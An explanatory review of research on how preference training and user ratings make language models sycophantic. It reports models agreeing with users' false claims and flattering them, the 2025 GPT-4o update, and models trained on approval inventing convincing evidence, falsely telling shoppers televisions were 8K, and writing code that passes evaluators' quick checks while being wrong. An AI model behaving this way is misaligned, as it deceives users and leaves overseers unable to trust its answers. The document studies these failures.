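Correcting for length may not prevent over-optimisation in general. In the 2024 study of DPO, adding a length correction to the training objective didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

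### How a wrong answer can win by agreeing

Raters can easily see how long an answer is, but they may not know when it agrees with a mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, including truthfulness and how well the answer matched the user's views. The researchers then used these features to predict which answer the crowdworkers had chosen.

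Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer crowdworkers chose. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and crowdworkers also tended to choose truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when agreeing with the user conflicts with being accurate. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers that agreed with each one, keeping the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored these answers above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a persuasive explanation has advantages over a bare correction besides agreement. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions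 the agreeing answers still scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's false claim and couldn't look anything up. Their mistakes therefore show that a well-written falsehood can fool people, not that people like to hear their own views repeated.

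### How training can multiply agreement

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to what users said they liked and to repeat their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to choose among several answers from an earlier Claude model (best-of-n sampling), the answers became less likely to repeat users' mistakes.

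Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimisation increases agreement with a false claim exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. A small difference in scores can then have a large effect.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.2 higher than every correction. That gap corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer in just 55% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of agreeing by

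exp(0.2 / 0.1) ≈ 7.4

so the trained model agrees 65% of the time. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, training would raise that to 7%. The increase is therefore largest in percentage points when the model was unsure to begin with.

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

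Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will increase more if the person who wrote the prompt also picks the answer, because people tend to choose answers that share their misconceptions. They didn't test this. If the conjecture is right, end users are better than paid raters at judging whether an answer is relevant to what they meant, but worse at judging whether it should have agreed with them.

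### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, from pretrained to fully trained (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026). The pretrained models already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable stranger.

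The tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects appeared later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every model with further training gave way more often. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after supervised training and weakened after DPO. In OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, it grew with supervised training and again with DPO. The effect of preference training therefore seems to depend on the data and the rest of the training process. The models in the main experiments had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, so models that reason before they answer may behave differently.

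### A limit on agreeing with false claims

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false claims. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false claim. In the example above, the penalty is 0.2, which brings the trained model back to agreeing 20% of the time.

This correction nearly sets a hard limit on one kind of inaccuracy, but it only keeps the model from getting worse. It also requires knowing which claims are false and detecting when an answer agrees with them, which is hard when the agreement is only implied. The researchers didn't test this exact correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. SearchLLM's reward applied a softer version of the idea to invented facts.

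Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored an answer. This helped the reward model select truthful answers, but it remained far worse than a perfect judge of truth. Without the request, when the reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, its picks still agreed with about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge's picks would have agreed with about 25%.

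### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In the update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

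Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests generally looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. A small A/B test suggested users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway, giving the test results more weight than the testers' impressions.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people use the product. If the new model had learned to earn thumbs-ups through flattery, the flattery would also have improved its test results.

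On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It said that problems with personality, reliability or invented facts could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let some users try new versions early, and give more weight to expert testers and to users' long-term satisfaction.

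OpenAI published no measurements, so its account can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed or whether the new process works better. A thumbs-up, like a "love" reaction, rates one answer instead of comparing two. The episode is good evidence that users' immediate approval can lead a company to release a worse model, but Han and colleagues' controlled experiment with "love" reactions is better evidence of what training on such approval does.

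### More engaging news that is also more divisive

Training can do exactly what the developer asked and still cause harm if the preferences leave out something else the developer cares about. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, studied this with 13,508 articles from *The New York Times*. They had GPT-4o-mini write a more engaging and a less engaging version of each article, then used DPO to train Llama 3 8B to favour the more engaging versions.

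A different language model, Gemini, compared the results with the originals on 983 articles that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Training goal | Change in engagement score | Change in polarisation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement only | +2.57 | +1.75 |
| Engagement and limited polarisation | +2.13 | +0.80 |

Polarisation, meaning how politically divisive the text is, rose because the training pairs differed in it as well as in engagement. On a scale from 1 to 10, the more engaging versions averaged 5.9 for polarisation and the less engaging ones 3.1. Nothing in the pairs indicated which of the two differences the researchers wanted.

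For the second model, Cheng and colleagues added pairs that marked the less polarising version as better, and they weighted engagement and low polarisation equally. This removed more than half of the increase in polarisation and about a sixth of the gain in engagement. Reducing polarisation further meant losing much more engagement. Across nine models, raising the weight on reducing polarisation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the polarisation score by about 0.6 points and the engagement score by about 1.1.

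Language models wrote the articles, labelled the pairs and produced these scores, although checks with human raters supported the main findings. The researchers measured how divisive the text was, but not whether it changed anyone's views. To use their remedy, they also had to know in advance that polarisation was the side effect to look for, whereas OpenAI released its April update without a test for sycophancy.

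## Does a preferred answer leave the user better off?

When users can't check an answer at the time, their approval is a weak guide to how well it will serve them. In experiments with shopping advice, reading questions and code, training on real or simulated approval made bad answers more convincing without making answers better. In conversations about personal conflicts, people preferred a model that took their side, even though it left them less willing to apologise. There is less evidence on how people fare over weeks, and the effects found so far are small.

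### Judging advice before following it

Someone who laughs at a joke has already benefited from it, but the value of advice depends on what the user does next and how that turns out. A user who rates advice right after reading it is predicting how well it will work, and the advice itself has just influenced that prediction.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the listing for one model doesn't mention resolution. Among televisions with listings like this, 30% are 8K. A suitable purchase counts as +1, an unsuitable one as −1 and no purchase as 0. If a chatbot says the resolution is unknown, the shopper expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying and doesn't buy. If the chatbot recommends the television so confidently that the shopper becomes 90% sure it is 8K, the shopper expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, buys it and gives the chatbot a good rating. The true average result of buying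 is still −0.4, so training on ratings collected before shoppers learn the resolution rewards false confidence.

### Shoppers who were satisfied until they found out

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see a table of three products, each with a price and eight features, but customers had to ask it about them. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers. It decided whether to buy and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers used 10,000 of these choices to train small Llama models, some with PPO and some with DPO.

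Each result's score, called its "true utility", was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $500 for a suitable product when the cheapest one cost $400 would score 0.8.

When the simulated customers chose right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Satisfaction and utility also diverged in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

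To fix this, the researchers kept the comparisons but delayed the judgment. After the simulated customer decides, a language model predicts the outcome, such as whether the television really is 8K, and the customer then compares the conversations. The predicted outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so raising the customer's hopes no longer earns a better score. Training on these hindsight comparisons raised both satisfaction and true utility.

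Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, gave them product requirements such as 8K resolution, and randomly assigned them to a chatbot trained on immediate judgments or one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it. The researchers counted a return as regret. Everyone also gave a second rating.

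| Measure | Immediate judgments | Hindsight judgments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users first rated the two chatbots almost equally on immediate satisfaction, so a developer who looked only at that rating would have had no reason to prefer either. But people who used the chatbot trained on immediate judgments ended up worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

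Everyone in the human experiment used a chatbot with preference training, so the experiment isolates the effect of when the judgments were made. The evidence that ordinary preference training lowered utility comes from the simulation, in which a language model supplied both the customers and their preferences. The shop also made deception unusually easy, because only the chatbot could see the products' features. Hindsight worked well partly because facts such as whether a television was 8K could be checked in a table, which isn't possible for questions such as whether someone should change careers.

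### Wrong answers became harder to catch

People can also approve of bad answers when they have the means to check them but not enough time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared supervised models with versions further trained with reinforcement learning.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. The researchers paid more for correct judgments.

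| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

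Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. After training on judgments of similar arguments, people were wrong about the model's answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

The supervised reading model also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and the model could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After reinforcement learning, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' tests. In one case, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the supervised model's program, yet the student's own tests revealed a mistake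 only in the supervised model's program.

The reward in the programming experiment came from the two easiest tests for each problem, so the result isn't direct evidence about preferences. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate students, who had relied on a few simple tests in a pilot. The Chatbot Arena result is the closest to ordinary preference training.

The time limit also matters, because reading a whole passage in three minutes would require about 1,250 words a minute, several times a normal reading speed. People with more time might have caught more errors, but many people ask a model about a long document because they don't plan to read it. The researchers also trained models on correctness itself, and those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem was therefore what the reward measured, not reinforcement learning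 itself.

### The model programmers liked less could still save them time

Wen and colleagues measured whether people could spot wrong answers, but not what happened to anyone who relied on one. For practical work, researchers can time people doing tasks. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without a model, while others had one that either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. Those without a model averaged 400 seconds per task.

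| Model | Change in time per task | Code suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness (1 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

The larger CodeLlama model saved programmers about a minute per task and the smaller one saved no time, yet programmers rated the larger one less helpful. They complained that its code suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Its chat replies also took about 10 seconds, twice as long as the other two models' replies.

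The results from Mozannar and colleagues are less clear than their conclusion that preferences do not correlate with performance. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table, but only its time saving was statistically significant. The difference in accepted suggestions between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. The best evidence for a conflict between preference and performance comes from the chat versions, where people using the larger CodeLlama finished tasks about 23% faster than people using the smaller one (plausible range 3% to 39%). None of the models detectably increased the number of tasks people completed.

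These models differed in much more than preference training, so the experiment tests preference as a measure of usefulness, not as a training signal. It also suggests that whether programmers keep the code they accept is a better measure, since they sometimes accept a suggestion just to look at it, then delete it. The researchers checked whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later, and suggestions from the two models that saved time were kept more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama.

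Flattery can do more damage than a slow reply, because users may not notice it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment in which novices tried to fix machine-learning programs with a model's help. Those with a highly sycophantic model relied on it too much and performed poorly. Most users didn't notice the sycophancy, so they couldn't have marked the model down for it.

### Advice that takes the user's side

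Whether advice about a quarrel was good is harder to measure than whether a program runs. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how right people felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. (This is not the Cheng who studied engaging news.)

They ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply, which either supported their behaviour or criticised it. The conflicts came from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The table shows how ratings on a 7-point scale differed between people who got the supportive model and those who got the critical one.

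| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Neither the tone nor the label detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

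The effects were on what people intended to do after a single conversation, and they were smallest in the most realistic experiment. Nobody independently judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

The researchers changed the model's behaviour without changing its training, so linking their results to preference training depends on the previous section's evidence that such training can increase sycophancy. However, their supportive model resembled real products in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading models do.

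### Is it 49% or 49 percentage points?

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. They report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as "49 percent more likely". The figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points.

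On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action in 39% of the answers that clearly took a side. The paper gives each model's result as a difference from that 39%, with an average of 48. The models would affirm about 87% of actions if this means percentage points, or about 58% if it means a relative increase. On the Reddit conflicts, the human baseline was 0%, so the models' 51% can only be a difference in points. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on AI flattery, also argues for percentage points and cites a press report that the most agreeable model affirmed 94%, 55 points more than humans.

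On general advice, the models affirmed users' actions more than twice as often as people did. The headline, as usually read, greatly understates this gap.

### Harm from agreement, or benefit from criticism?

Cheng and colleagues' comparison model disapproved of what the user had done, so their experiments can't show whether agreement made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. They acknowledge that they had no neutral model, because people often took neutral replies as approval.

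Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did create a neutral version in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, using a second step to remove approving language from each reply. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with an agreeing model didn't blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral model, and they were no less able to see the other side. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these results suggest that some of the effect they found came from criticism.

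Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with an agreeing chatbot, a challenging one or a popular chatbot without special instructions. Lee (2026) summarises the experiment, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. People enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies with more developed thoughts. The default chatbot, the comparison that matters most for current products, was close to the agreeing one in its effects on enjoyment and on the effort people put into their replies.

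People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write more just because they have to defend themselves. The result for the default chatbot is evidence of what users get today, but it can't show which stage of training was responsible.

Users may also mistake agreement for objectivity. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased. Asking users to rate a model's objectivity therefore wouldn't reliably expose flattery.

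### Three weeks with an agreeable adviser

Single conversations can't show whether these effects last. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeing, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no model. Those assigned a model had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about situations where approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

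People who used the agreeing model felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice than people who used the neutral one. By the end, they were almost as willing to seek personal advice from the model as from friends and family. Their satisfaction with their real social lives averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

That difference is statistically detectable but small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory in advance. Several other feared harms didn't appear. The agreeing model had no detectable effect on the time people spent with others, their intellectual humility or their general mood. It didn't make them rate themselves more favourably against the average person, although the experiments Hedrih describes found that effect. But the extra approval didn't bring detectable benefits outside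 the conversations either. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, in which participants often acted on a model's personal advice, but doing so didn't improve their well-being.

Asking people to rate a model after weeks of use may not solve the problem, because familiarity also affects ratings. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial with 992 people who sought relationship advice. Their views of a model's competence and usefulness depended more on repeated use than on whether the model had personal information about them.

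### When should a preference give way?

These results don't justify ignoring what people prefer. People read a bedtime story or play a role-playing game mostly for enjoyment, and there may be no later result to check. Someone talking about a bad day can also reasonably want comfort. A developer who overrides a user's preference has to know better than the user what is good for that user, and often doesn't. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a relationship as a good outcome, which it usually is, but someone leaving an abusive partner may be right not to try.

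However, people have preferences beyond the choices they make during a conversation, and they don't always stand by those choices. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they wanted when seeking advice. They valued emotional support and reassurance much more from people close to them than from an AI system, but valued practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both. Yet when 500 other people tried all three versions of the model, 55% most wanted to continue with the agreeing one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. Some people may therefore choose a model that gives them something other than what they wanted when they sought advice.

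Hindsight judgments partly avoid the charge of paternalism, since users still judge the outcome themselves. The shoppers who returned their televisions were acting on their own preferences, with better information. But hindsight only helps when people find out what happened, and someone who never apologised won't learn how the apology would have gone.

Average user ratings can miss rare or unnoticed harms, even when users give them after the outcomes are known. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 100 people that ibuprofen is safe to take with their blood pressure tablets, and two of them become seriously ill. If those two rate the answer 1 out of 5 and the other 98 rate it 5, the average is 4.92. A correct but less welcome warning that everyone rates 4 would score lower. Some of the 98 may also have higher blood pressure without feeling any different, so their ratings would not reflect that harm.

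The case for overriding a preference is strongest in situations like this one. The user wants safe treatment and likes the reassuring answer only because they believe it, so correcting the answer serves a goal they already have. The case is much weaker when the user knows the relevant facts and just wants sympathy.
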